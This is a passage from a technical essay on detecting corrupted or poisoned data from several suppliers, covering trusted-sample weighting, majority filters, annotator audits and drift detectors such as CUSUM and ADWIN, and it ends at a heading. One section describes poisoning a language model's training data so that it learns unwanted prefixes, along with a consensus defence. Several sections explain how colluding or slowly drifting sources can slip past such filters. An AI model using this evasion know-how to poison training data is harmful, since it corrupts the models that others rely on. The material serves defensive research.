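The method uses the pipeline's records of its own work, such as whether it found a customer's profile or how old a stored activity count is. Suppose these records show that age is missing for 60% of customers this week, and that the pipeline fills the gaps with a default value. To reproduce this fault, the operator takes past data with known labels, removes the age from a random 60% of customers, and fills in the same default. The operator then reproduces the change in customers by giving more weight to past customers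 who resemble the current ones in columns that the fault didn't affect. Running the model on the altered data gives an estimate of its current performance. Running it again with the ages restored shows how much a repair would help.

Leest and colleagues tested this method on 15 data sets with simulated faults. On the music-service data with missing values, its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.068 on average, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone and 0.112 for assuming that nothing had changed. For loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the smallest error in F1, 0.029 compared with 0.034 for the method.

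They also followed the music-service model over 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, the pipeline failed to find many customers' profiles, but fixing this would have improved the model very little. A wrong translation of payment codes mattered more. In week 8, the model's performance fell sharply as the share of customers who left nearly doubled. The method missed this fall, which was unrelated to the simulated faults.

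The main experiments assume that the operator has already identified each fault correctly, which is often the hard part. The estimates still improved on simpler methods when several faults occurred at once and the researchers left some unidentified. For outside suppliers, the operator may have no records of what happened to the data before delivery. Leest and colleagues don't cover faults in the labels, so the method wouldn't help with supplier C.

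### A holiday week

A baseline is only useful if the past data was clean and resembles the present. In a holiday week, the past data may be clean but too different from the present to be useful. A month of data contains several weekends, so comparing today with individual past days handles them, but the month contains no earlier Christmas to compare with.

Even with a long history, GATE can flag a normal holiday. Suppose it has a year of data and scores a holiday by averaging its distances to the closest 10% of past days, about 36 of them. If only five of those days were similar holidays, the other 31 are ordinary days and keep the score high. Shankar and colleagues suggest that engineers also compare a flagged day with past anomalies. If the closest match is last Thanksgiving, a holiday is the likely explanation, but engineers could then easily dismiss a real fault that begins the same week.

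Holding back the model may be right even when every value in the data is correct. Shankar and colleagues define a partition as corrupt if a model retrained on it performs worse the next day. By this definition, correct Christmas shopping data can count as corrupt, because a model trained on it may do badly once the holidays end.

The holiday also affects the following week, because the unusual days are now part of the baseline. If three of the last seven days were ten standard deviations away from normal, the standard deviation over the window is about five times its usual size. A fault that week produces a much smaller z-score than it would at other times.

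### A source that was corrupt from the first day

If a source was already corrupt when the operator connected it, comparing it with its own past shows no change and raises no alarm. The first alarm may come when someone repairs the source. Shankar and colleagues' definition of corruption has the same gap, since it requires a drop in performance compared with a recent average, and a model that has always performed poorly shows no drop.

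Checks at the start don't reliably close this gap. GATE's alarms seemed almost random until it had at least a week of data. Google's system also checks data against a *schema*, a list of rules such as which values a feature may take. Software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then edit it. If that data already contains −1, the draft may allow it, and an engineer can only correct this if they know that −1 is an error code.

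A moving baseline can create the same problem within a week. Suppose a statistic suddenly drops and stays at the new level, and its normal variation is tiny compared with the drop. Once m of the seven days in the baseline are faulty, the size of the z-score is

|z| = √((7 − m)/m)

whatever the size of the drop. The z-score is very large on the first day, about 2.4 on the second and 1.6 on the third. By the eighth day the whole baseline is faulty and the new level looks normal. An operator who looks for z-scores above 3 gets one alarm, on the first day, and another when the fault is repaired. Leaving flagged days out of the baseline avoids this. GATE leaves out known anomalies when it compares daily vectors, but its formula for the z-scores includes all seven days. A drop that comes slowly enough may not cause even the first alarm.

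Suppose supplier C had labelled 13% of its messages as spam from the first week instead of reaching that level in week 15. Its rate would have been steady, so no comparison with its own history would reveal a problem. A comparison with the other four suppliers would give a z of about 3.6 in the first week.

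## Comparing a source with trusted data or with other sources

To find a source that was already corrupt when it joined, an operator needs data from outside that source to compare it with. This can be a trusted sample, whose items have been checked. Checking takes time and money, so the sample is usually small, perhaps a few hundred items compared with many thousands of unchecked ones. An operator without a trusted sample can only compare the sources with each other.

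### Weighting sources against a trusted sample

Konstantinov and Lampert use the trusted sample to decide how much each source should count in training. Their algorithm first estimates the discrepancy (the largest gap in any model's average loss) between each source and the sample. It then gives each source i a weight w_i. The weights can't be negative, they add up to 1, and they minimise

Σ w_i · d_H(S_i, T) + λ √(Σ w_i² / m_i)

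Here S_i is the data from source i, m_i is the number of items in it, and T is the trusted sample. The operator then trains a model on all the sources, multiplying the average loss on each source by that source's weight.

The first term is small when most of the weight is on sources that resemble the trusted sample. The second term is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to its number of items, because using more data reduces the effect of chance. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is very large, the algorithm pools all the data. As λ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the trusted sample, which is the sample itself if the operator includes it as a source. Konstantinov and Lampert choose λ by cross-validation, holding out each fifth of the trusted sample in turn and keeping the λ whose models do best on the held-out parts.

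Suppose five suppliers deliver 2,000 messages each. Four have the same discrepancy from the sample, and supplier C's is higher by 0.03. With λ = 5, C gets a weight of about 10% and the others about 22.5% each. With λ = 1, C gets no weight, because its excess of 0.03 is above the cut-off of λ/√8,000, or about 0.011.

The researchers tested the algorithm on predicting whether reviews of 957 Amazon products were positive. They used 100 reviews of one product as the trusted sample and 100 reviews of each other product as a source. The algorithm's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted sample alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews together. These gains are modest. Nobody had corrupted the reviews, but some products were less relevant than others.

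In a second experiment, they divided photographs of animals into 60 groups of 500, used one group as the trusted sample and corrupted some of the other 59. They tested six kinds of corruption, such as shuffled labels and blurred images, on 85 prediction tasks, for a total of 510 combinations. With 50 of the 59 sources corrupted, the algorithm clearly beat pooling in 468 combinations and the sample alone in 442, and it was never clearly worse than either. With all 59 corrupted, it did about as well as the sample alone. These corruptions were crude, though, and none imitated an attacker who tries to stay close to the trusted sample.

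### Why most of the data can be corrupt

The algorithm compares each source only with the trusted sample, so supplier A's discrepancy doesn't depend on whether the other suppliers are honest. If A is the only honest supplier, its discrepancy is still small.

Methods that rely on the other sources lack this advantage. One alternative in the photograph experiment trained a model on each source and took a kind of median of the models. Konstantinov and Lampert's algorithm was clearly better than this method in only 32 of the 510 combinations when ten sources were corrupted, but in 504 when 50 were.

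Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain why some outside information is necessary. Suppose half of the data is real and the other half looks the same except that someone has shifted its average. No algorithm can tell from the data alone which half is real. An algorithm may still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and a small number of verified items can then identify that answer. The number of verified items needed grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, so choosing among a thousand answers takes only about ten times as many as choosing between two.

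That calculation applies when the candidate answers are far apart. A small sample is much less useful against subtle corruption. If the operator has checked 500 messages and found 10% spam, comparing them with supplier C's 13% in week 15 gives a z of about 1.95, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Comparing C with the other four suppliers gave a z of 3.6, because together they deliver 8,000 messages. A trusted sample also goes out of date. If the operator checked its messages in June and customers get different mail in December, every honest supplier's data will drift away from the sample.

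### Comparing the sources with each other

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a filter that needs no trusted sample. The filter estimates the discrepancy between every pair of sources and accepts a source if its discrepancy with at least half of the others is within a threshold. The operator then pools the accepted sources and trains on them as usual.

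Their attacker knows the algorithm, sees all the data and can replace the data of the corrupted sources with anything. The only limit is that it corrupts fewer than half of the sources. The honest sources all draw their items from the same distribution.

The proof uses a quantity s, the most by which any model's average loss on one honest source is likely to differ from its true average loss. Two honest sources therefore differ by at most 2s, which is used as the threshold. Since honest sources are in the majority, each is within 2s of at least half of the others and is accepted. A corrupted source that is accepted must also be within 2s of at least half of the others. There are too few corrupted sources to make up that half, so it includes at least one honest source. Any model's average loss on the corrupted source is then within 2s of its loss on that honest source, and so within 3s of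 its true average loss.

The filter may accept poisoned data, but only if the poison hardly changes any model's average loss. An attack on one company's messages could still pass the filter.

If there are k honest sources with m items each, and a share α of all sources is corrupted, the extra loss from training on the accepted data is of the order

1/√(km) + α/√m

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual error from learning on all the honest data. The second is the price of corruption. It is the error from learning on one source, multiplied by the share of corrupted sources. The filter doesn't need to know α, and if no source is corrupt, the second term disappears.

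With 2,000 messages per supplier, learning from a single honest supplier gives 1/√2,000, or about 0.022. With five suppliers, one of them corrupted, the formula gives 0.011 + 0.004, or about 0.016. With two corrupted, it gives about 0.022, so pooling has almost no benefit. These figures are a rough guide at best because the formula omits constants.

### One corrupted supplier, then three

Suppose the discrepancy between two honest suppliers is typically 0.04 by chance, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.08. Supplier C gives false labels to a fifth of its messages, so its discrepancy with each honest supplier is about 0.2. With five suppliers, the filter accepts a source if its discrepancy with at least two of the other four is within the threshold.

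| Supplier | Close to, if only C is corrupt | Result | Close to, if C, D and E collude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | accepted | B | rejected |
| B | A, D, E | accepted | A | rejected |
| C | none | rejected | D, E | accepted |
| D | A, B, E | accepted | C, E | accepted |
| E | A, B, D | accepted | C, D | accepted |

When C, D and E use the same false labels, the filter accepts all three and throws out the two honest suppliers. The operator would do better to pool all the data without the filter, since that would keep the honest data. The operator can't detect the mistake from the discrepancies, because they would be the same if A and B were colluding and the filter had worked correctly. With a trusted sample, the operator could tell which group is honest.

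Three corrupted suppliers do less damage if they don't coordinate. When each makes different errors, no supplier, including A and B, is close to two others. The filter then accepts none of them, so the operator can at least tell that something is wrong.

The threshold of 0.08 in this example is much lower than the one in the proof, which has to hold for every possible distribution. For five suppliers with 2,000 messages each and 95% confidence, one part of the bound used in the paper puts the threshold above 0.15, before accounting for the models' complexity. If C gave false labels to 3% of its messages and otherwise resembled the others, it would pass. To bring that part below 0.03, each supplier would have to deliver more than 53,000 messages, which would take about half a year.

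*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) reports that the 2020 filter had almost no effect on realistic data sets, because it removes only sources that it identifies with high confidence as manipulated. The filter is mainly useful as a proof that learning is possible. To use it in practice, an operator has to set a lower threshold, for example by comparing random partitions, and loses the formal guarantee.

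### What merging loses

The usual practice is to pool all the data and train on it, perhaps with a method that tolerates some bad items. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that training this way loses the guarantee, even if the attacker controls only a minority of the sources.

Suppose four honest suppliers together deliver 800 messages from one bank, all correctly labeled as legitimate. Supplier C delivers another 800 messages of the same kind but labels them "spam". In the merged data, half of the bank's messages have each label, and no learner can determine which label is right. If the operator still knows who supplied each message, it can see that C disagrees with the other four suppliers.

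The proof uses the same idea. For any learner that merges the data first, there is a case in which a perfect model exists, but the learner has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above

α / (8(1 − α))

With one supplier in five corrupted, the bound is about 3%, and it doesn't shrink however much data the suppliers deliver. Merging the data reduces the problem to learning from a single corrupted data set, for which researchers had long known such limits. A pipeline that discards the supplier's name on arrival therefore loses a defence that collecting more messages can't restore.

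Merging sources does less harm when there is no attacker. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) considers sources that vary in quality and are drawn independently at random from the same pool. If the sources are on average at least a distance ε from being uninformative, a learner that doesn't know which source each item came from needs at most on the order of 1/ε times as much data as one that does. More data can therefore make up for lost provenance when sources are merely unreliable, but not when an attacker chooses the bad data to cancel out the good.

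### More sources or more data from each

The term α/√m in the formula above depends on the number of items per source but not on the number of sources. If a fifth of the suppliers are always corrupt, going from five suppliers to five thousand doesn't shrink it. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that every learner, not just this filter, has more than a 5% chance of an error above α/(8m) in some cases, whatever the number of sources.

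That floor is about 0.001% for suppliers with 2,000 messages each, too small for any operator to notice, and 0.25% for phones that contribute ten messages each. The filter achieves α/√m, which is well above the floor, and the paper does not close this gap.

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, close the gap for the simpler task of estimating how often each of a set of values occurs. One of their examples is estimating which words people mean when they make a particular typing error. Each phone supplies only a few cases, some people have wider fingers than others, and a group of users may coordinate to embarrass the company. Qiao and Valiant show that if all honest sources have the same distribution, the best possible error is of order α/√m, even with infinitely many sources.

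A source with few items varies a lot by chance. Among phones with ten messages each, some will have no spam and others will have three spam messages, so a corrupted phone can add one without looking unusual. Including more phones averages out the chance variation but not the added spam, because a similar share of the new phones will be corrupted. With more messages per phone, the spam rates of honest phones become more alike, so a corrupted phone can't raise its rate as much without looking unusual.

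This gives the operator of the spam filter a reason to prefer a few suppliers with large deliveries over many with small ones. But with five suppliers, an attacker needs to control only three.

### Most sources are honest

Both the filter and the informal habit of trusting sources that agree assume that most sources are honest, that honest sources resemble each other, and that corruption arises independently in different sources, so corrupt sources rarely agree. If all three assumptions hold, a source that agrees with most of the others is probably honest, or at least close enough to the honest sources to do little damage.

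The main objection to the first premise is that an attacker can create sources. If anyone can open an account and send data, one person can open a thousand, so the number of accounts doesn't show how many people are behind them. Qiao and Valiant point out that no method can give a useful estimate once half of the sources are corrupt, because there is then no way to tell which distribution is real and which is the attacker's.

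One option is to count parties that are hard to fake. A company that buys from five suppliers under contract can check that they have different owners, but it can't do this for anonymous accounts. Another option is to stop assuming that most sources are honest and use a trusted sample, as Charikar and colleagues propose.

Konstantinov and colleagues also consider an attacker who sees every supplier's data before choosing which ones to corrupt. Their filter still works if fewer than half of the suppliers are corrupted, but its guarantee is somewhat weaker, with the fourth root of α replacing α. They suspect that this loss comes from their method of proof.

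### Honest sources resemble each other

The second premise often fails for ordinary reasons. *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026) gives the examples of hospitals with different patients, devices with different patterns of use and studies with different protocols. A children's hospital will differ from most other hospitals even without a fault or an attack. The paper notes that pooling everything introduces bias, learning from each source separately wastes data, and a few corrupt sources can ruin any method that shares information carelessly.

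Qiao and Valiant allow each honest source to differ from the target distribution by up to η. The best possible error is then of order η + α/√m. The α/√m term shrinks as sources deliver more data, but the η term doesn't, because an attacker can stay within the range of normal differences. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) studies the same problem for crowdsourcing, where users differ slightly and each honest user has too little data to learn from alone. If the operator allows honest suppliers' spam rates to differ by three percentage points, supplier C's 13% is within the allowance.

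FLEA is a more practical reply. Iofinova and colleagues designed it for training models that are both accurate and fair to two groups of people, such as men and women. They define unfairness as the difference in how often the model makes a positive decision about each group. FLEA measures the distance between two sources by adding up

- their discrepancy
- the largest gap in unfairness that any model shows between them
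- the difference in the share of people from one group

FLEA ranks the sources instead of using a fixed threshold. With five sources, it scores each by its distance from the second-closest of the other four and keeps the three with the lowest scores. If the majority is honest, an honest source is close to at least two other honest sources, so its score is low. A corrupted source far from the honest ones is close to at most one source, the other corrupted one, so its score is high.

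Iofinova and colleagues prove that FLEA's error is at most a term proportional to η plus an amount due to chance, if η is small and the sources are large enough. They tested FLEA with ten kinds of corruption and with no corruption. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the lowest fairness in these tests, where 100% fairness means equal rates of positive decisions for both groups. Adult is a standard benchmark that they split at random into five similar sources. The census data has 51 sources, one per US state, with real differences between them.

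| Training data | Adult, 2 of 5 corrupt | Census, 20 of 51 corrupt | Census, 25 of 51 corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources pooled | 66.2% / 77.6% | 71.2% / 73.4% | 58.2% / 73.9% |
| Sources accepted by the 2020 filter | 69.3% / 77.6% | 71.2% / 73.4% | 58.2% / 73.9% |
| Sources kept by FLEA | 70.2% / 97.9% | 75.3% / 99.4% | 74.0% / 94.2% |
| Honest sources only | 70.3% / 98.2% | 75.3% / 99.7% | 75.1% / 99.6% |

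FLEA performs almost as well as training on only the honest sources until nearly half of the states are corrupt. Iofinova and colleagues suspect that differences between states, together with chance, then make it too hard to choose the right 26 states. The attacks included flipped labels, shuffled group membership and a published method for making models unfair. None appears to have been designed to evade FLEA.

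With five suppliers, FLEA's ranking always drops the two that differ most from the rest, even if all five are honest. A children's hospital would be likely to be dropped. The model might then do badly on children despite high average accuracy, even though nobody had attacked it. The operator can reduce this risk by checking whether a source has become more unusual than it used to be, though that again assumes that its past data was clean.

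### Corruption arises independently

The filter's proof allows corrupt sources to collude, so it doesn't directly depend on the third premise. But people often believe in an honest majority because they assume the sources are independent. If each of five suppliers independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the probability that three or more are corrupt is about 0.9%. If C, D and E all buy their labels from the same subcontractor, which has a 10% chance of being corrupt, that probability is at least 10%.

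Shared upstream data is easy to overlook. Suppliers may copy from the same website, use the same labelling software or label with the same language model. They then agree with each other whether or not they are right, and the filter counts one shared error as three independent confirmations. Even if every supplier is honest, a bug in software that three of them use would be enough for the filter to reject the two that don't use it.

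The operator can use provenance records to group suppliers by where their data originally came from, and count C, D and E as one source. That leaves three sources instead of five, so the operator has less protection than it thought. This grouping depends on suppliers disclosing their own suppliers.

Genuine independence can even replace the honest majority. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, start from the idea that data sets collected separately for the same task will teach the same useful skill but have different unwanted effects. They train one copy of a language model on each supplier's data. The copies then write new training answers together, one word or word fragment at a time. In the simplest version, each possible next fragment v gets the score

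score(v) = min_i p_i(v)

where p_i(v) is the probability that copy i gives it. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1, and a fresh model learns from the resulting answers. If one copy gives a fragment a probability of 95% and another gives it 1%, the score is 1%, whereas averaging would give 48%.

In one test, two data sets both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, and each also taught it to begin with its own prefix, "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". Narang and colleagues report that the method suppressed the prefixes and the final model kept the joke. Both sources were corrupt, so there was no honest majority. The method needs only that more sources teach the useful behaviour than teach any one unwanted behaviour. If both suppliers had copied the "Eagle:" data from the same place, the minimum would have preserved that prefix too.

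### Warnings and lasting exclusion

When supplier C disagrees with the others, an operator can buy fewer messages from it next week or end its contract. Zhang, Wang and Tian (2026), in *ALIVE*, propose that these two actions should require different amounts of evidence. Ending the contract is harder to reverse than buying fewer messages, and it also cuts off the data that could have shown that C was right.

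Their method applies to annotators who label the same items. It picks items at random for an audit, has every annotator label them, and records how often each annotator disagrees with the majority. Items without a majority of more than half don't count. With S annotators, the method issues a warning about one of them once

- there are at least eight audited items
- the annotator's disagreement rate is above 1/S
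- the rate is also above the average of the others

A warning reduces the annotator's share of the work but never to zero, and it ends if the rate falls again.

Exclusion is permanent and needs more. The method puts a margin of error r around each disagreement rate after n audited items:

r = √( ln(2S·n(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

Here δ is the accepted risk of a wrong exclusion, for example 5%. The operator excludes an annotator only if the annotator's rate minus r exceeds both 1/S and the average of the others' rates plus r. This must hold at two successive checks, each with new audit items, and the remaining annotators must be able to supply enough data. The margin r is wide because it has to hold at every check, however often the operator looks. With four annotators and δ = 5%, r is about 15 percentage points after 384 items and 3.4 points after 10,000.

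Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk of ever excluding an annotator who doesn't meet the condition is at most δ if the audit order is random and the labels don't change. They tested the method on photographs with simulated annotators. Most tests had four annotators, three who were always right and one who gave false labels to a fixed share of items. The 60% case had five annotators, two of whom gave false labels. Each row shows the result of 40 runs and the average change in accuracy compared with a simple method without audits.

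| Share of false labels | Runs with a warning | Runs with an exclusion | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 40% | 40 | 40 | −0.24 |
| 60% | 40 | 40 | +0.62 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | +0.55 |

The method excluded only the right annotators. It excluded nobody at 20% because it wasn't designed to act below its threshold of 1/4. In a further test, four annotators were each wrong on a quarter of the items, so none deserved exclusion. The method excluded nobody in any of the 40 runs, while a rule that acted on the raw rates excluded somebody in every run.

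At 40%, the method found the bad annotator every time but still lowered accuracy, because the audits took 13% of the items acquired, effort that could have gone into training data. Averaged over all four cases, the gain over the simple method was 0.20 percentage points, which didn't meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance. Permanent exclusion did better than warnings alone by 0.19 points.

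With a tighter way of calculating the margin, the bad annotator stood out after fewer audited items. The median fell from 304 to 96 at 40% false labels and from 171 to 62 at 60%, but was 48 with both methods at 80%. The tighter method requires a clear majority on every item.

These rules would not exclude supplier C. With five suppliers, the threshold is 20%, and C gives false labels to at most 3% of its messages in week 15. If the operator lowered the threshold to 1%, the original margin would typically require about 61,000 messages, each labelled by all five suppliers.

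Zhang and colleagues stress that a worker who disagrees with the majority may still be right. They tested this on real data in which 39 workers had each answered the same 108 yes-or-no questions. The majority answer was right on 75.9% of the questions, while a method that estimates each worker's reliability was right on 88.9%. A worker's rate of disagreement with the majority can differ from their true error rate by as much as the majority's own error rate, which here is about 24 percentage points. Comparing workers with the majority can therefore make an expert who is right when most others are wrong look unreliable, and it misses errors that most workers share.

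A cautious rule can require a lot of evidence. In the same data, sixteen workers disagreed with the majority more often than the average of the others. With the original margin, the method never singled out any of them in 10,000 random orderings of the questions. With the tighter margin it did, but typically only after 95 of the 108 questions.

In the five-supplier example, C's extra spam labels could be correct. If a new kind of fraud is spreading and only C's staff recognise it, C will disagree with the other four on the messages that matter most. Someone has to read those messages to find out whether C is right. The guarantee also assumes that each supplier's labels stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a supplier like C, whose labelling changes a little every week.

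## Detecting change that comes slowly

Supplier C's share of spam labels rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, and chance alone moves it by more than that. With 2,000 messages a week and a true rate of 10%, the standard error of one week's share (its typical chance variation) is

√(0.10 × 0.90/2,000) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. One week's rise is less than a third of this. To find it, an operator has to combine evidence from several weeks, and some common baselines make that impossible.

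To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each week's share equals its expected value: 10.2% in the first week of the change, 10.4% in the second, and so on. With real data, chance would often make an alarm come a week or two earlier or later.

### Fixed and moving baselines

If the operator compares each week with the week before, the difference is always 0.2 points. The standard error of that difference is 0.67 × √2, or 0.95 points, so z stays at about 0.2 however far C's rate climbs. After a year, C would label a fifth of its messages as spam, and the weekly comparison would still show almost no change.

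A trailing baseline, such as the average of the last four weeks, helps only a little. That average lags 2.5 weeks behind the current week, so the difference is 0.5 points and z is about 0.67. The difference doesn't grow over time either, because the baseline rises as fast as the data. The operator would need a trailing baseline of about 20 weeks to get a z of 3. The seven-day baseline in Meta's system has the same weakness.

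With a baseline fixed at 10%, the difference grows to 0.2t points in week t, so z is about 0.3t. A common rule in factories is to raise an alarm when z exceeds 3, which happens here in week 11. By then C has delivered 264 extra spam labels.

### CUSUM

The rule with a fixed baseline still looks at one week at a time. In week 10, z is 2.98 and there is no alarm, although z has been positive for ten weeks in a row. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds these weeks together:

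S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

S starts at zero, and the operator raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. While nothing has changed, z averages zero, so subtracting the allowance k every week tends to bring S back to zero. Once z averages more than k, S climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long normal period would push S far below zero, and a later change would first have to make up the difference.

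The allowance comes from comparing two hypotheses. Suppose z has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 before the change and d after it. The logarithm of how much more likely a value z is under the second hypothesis is

dz − d²/2 = d(z − d/2)

so CUSUM with k = d/2 adds up the evidence for a change of size d. An allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error, which is 0.67 points for C. With this allowance and a limit of 5, the sum develops as follows.

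| Week | Share labelled spam | z | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10.6% | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 10.8% | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 11.0% | 1.49 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 11.2% | 1.79 | 3.46 |
| 7 | 11.4% | 2.09 | 5.05 |

The alarm comes in week 7, after about 112 extra spam labels, though no single week was very unusual. This gain doesn't require more frequent false alarms. If C's rate never changed, a standard approximation puts the average time to a false alarm at about 940 weeks for this CUSUM, compared with about 740 weeks for the rule that raises an alarm when z exceeds 3.

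The name CUSUM also covers a different family of statistics. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) explains that these typically compare an estimate from a training period with one from all the data since monitoring began. Data from before the change dilutes its effect on the second estimate. Page's version largely avoids this by returning to zero.

### The trade between false alarms and delay

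With an allowance of 0.5, the choice of limit has these effects for supplier C:

| Limit | Alarm | Extra spam labels by then | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | week 6 | 84 | 2.3 years |
| 5 | week 7 | 112 | 18 years |
| 8 | week 9 | 180 | about 370 years |

These times are for one supplier. With five suppliers and a limit of 5, the operator should expect a false alarm every three to four years.

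Waiting two more weeks makes false alarms about 20 times rarer in this example. This favourable trade reflects a general result. Let γ be the average time to a false alarm. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden defined the delay of a method by its worst case, over all times at which the change could start and all data that could precede it. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) gives his lower bound on this delay for large γ as

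log γ / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average evidence for the change that each new observation adds. For a shift of d standard errors, D is d²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The history *Beyond boundaries* (2024) reports that Lorden showed CUSUM reaches the bound as γ grows. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that George Moustakides later proved CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

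That proof assumes that the distribution changes once, to a known new one, and stays there, but Supplier C's rate keeps rising. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) shows that the CUSUM for such data can no longer be computed with a simple recursion. The detector has to recheck possible starting times for the change with each new observation, and the paper limits this to a recent window to keep the computation manageable.

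Supplier C's operator would gain little from the extra work. For a steady trend of b standard errors a week, the approximate delay in *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) is

(6 log γ / b²)^(1/3)

With b = 0.3 and γ = 940 weeks, this gives a little under eight weeks, about the same as the simple CUSUM. A specialised method can help when false alarms have to be extremely rare. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* finds that, in that case, a likelihood-ratio chart designed for linear trends performs best overall among the five methods it compares.

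Slower drift is harder to detect and does more damage before the alarm. If C's rate rose by only 0.1 points a week, the CUSUM with limit 5 would raise an alarm in week 12 instead of week 7. By then, C would have delivered 156 extra spam labels instead of 112.

CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline. An estimate of C's normal rate from only four weeks of data has a standard error of 0.34 points, half that of a single week. If the estimate is too low by that amount, z averages 0.5 when nothing has changed, which cancels the allowance. The average time to a false alarm then falls from 940 weeks to about 38. A fixed baseline therefore needs a long clean history, which a new supplier doesn't have.

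### Page-Hinkley

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM that doesn't need a fixed baseline. It compares each value x_i with x̄_i, the average of all values so far:

m_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − a), summed over i from 1 to t

The test raises an alarm when m_t exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ. The tolerance a has the same role as CUSUM's allowance.

Since the running average includes the drifting data, it slowly follows the change. This effect is weaker when more clean data came before the drift. With settings equivalent to those of the CUSUM and a year of clean history, the test would raise an alarm about supplier C in week 8. If monitoring began in the same week as the drift, the alarm would come in week 13.

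### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, sets the length of its baseline from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast the data will change. It keeps a window of recent items, which grows while the data is stable. As new items arrive, it splits the window into an older and a newer part at different points and compares their averages. If the averages for any split differ by more than a threshold, it reports a change and drops the older data.

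For a window of n items with variance σ², split into parts of n₀ and n₁ items, one version of the threshold is

√((2σ²/m) · ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

A smaller δ means fewer false alarms. With δ = 0.002 and a year of clean history, ADWIN would detect C's rising share in about week 12. This is later than with CUSUM, partly because the threshold has to allow for the many possible splits. But ADWIN doesn't require the operator to specify a normal rate or the size of the change.

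*Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that if the mean drifts steadily by b per item, ADWIN's window is likely to grow until its length is of order b^(−2/3). Across a window of that length, the mean moves by about b^(1/3), which is of the same order as the chance error of the window's average. If the drift is eight times slower, the window becomes about four times longer and the undetected movement inside it halves. This suits an operator who wants an up-to-date average, but a source can keep drifting while ADWIN drops the oldest data. The operator therefore has to record how far the average has moved in total.

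*FLAME* (2024) describes ADWIN as effective against gradual drift because its window can grow long. An experiment in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) seems to contradict this. It simulated streams of 10,000 items in which the rule for the labels changed halfway through, either at once or over 1,000 items, and used ADWIN on the model's errors to decide when to retrain. When the change was gradual, the model retrained this way was right on 55.2% of items after the drift began, compared with 71.2% when it was retrained on a fixed schedule and 50.1% when it was never retrained.

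Dasari's experiment mainly shows that tuning a detector for sudden drift can make it nearly useless for gradual drift. Dasari chose ADWIN's settings by their performance on sudden drift and set its window to 500 items, half the length of the transition. A window that short removes the advantage that *FLAME* describes, so the experiment is weak evidence for Dasari's conclusion that ADWIN is blind to gradual drift.

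The experiment also shows a problem with monitoring a model's errors. When the model learned a little from every item, ADWIN triggered no retraining in any of the 27 gradual-drift runs in the first phase. The model had kept up with the new rule, so its errors hardly rose. This did no harm because the new rule was correct, but the model would have learned wrong labels just as smoothly. ADWIN works with any numeric input, as *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out, so an operator can apply it to the share of a supplier's items labelled spam instead of to the model's errors.

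### All five suppliers rise together

Suppose that the rates of all five suppliers, not just C's, rise by 0.2 points a week. Each supplier's CUSUM then raises an alarm in week 7. If the operator pools the suppliers, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the alarm comes in week 5. But a comparison between the suppliers shows nothing in any week, since they all have the same rate. Using both comparisons narrows down the cause:

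| Compared with its own past | Compared with the other sources | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Different | A cause specific to this source: a bug, a change in its customers or tampering |
| Changed | Similar | A shared cause: more spam everywhere, a season, common labelling software or a fault in the operator's own pipeline |
| Unchanged | Different from the start | A lasting difference in customers or practice, or corruption that began before monitoring |
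| Unchanged | Newly different | The others moved and this source didn't, perhaps because it is resending old data |

None of these patterns is conclusive. For example, if all five suppliers use the same labelling tool and an update makes it stricter, the result looks just like a real rise in spam.

The operator can also run a CUSUM on the gap between C's rate and the average rate of the other four suppliers. A rise that affects everyone, such as extra spam in December, cancels out. The gap has a slightly larger standard error than C's own rate, 0.75 points instead of 0.67, so if only C drifts, the alarm comes in week 8 instead of week 7. The one-week delay is worth accepting to remove seasonal false alarms, provided that the season affects all suppliers about equally.

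### The Boiling Frog study

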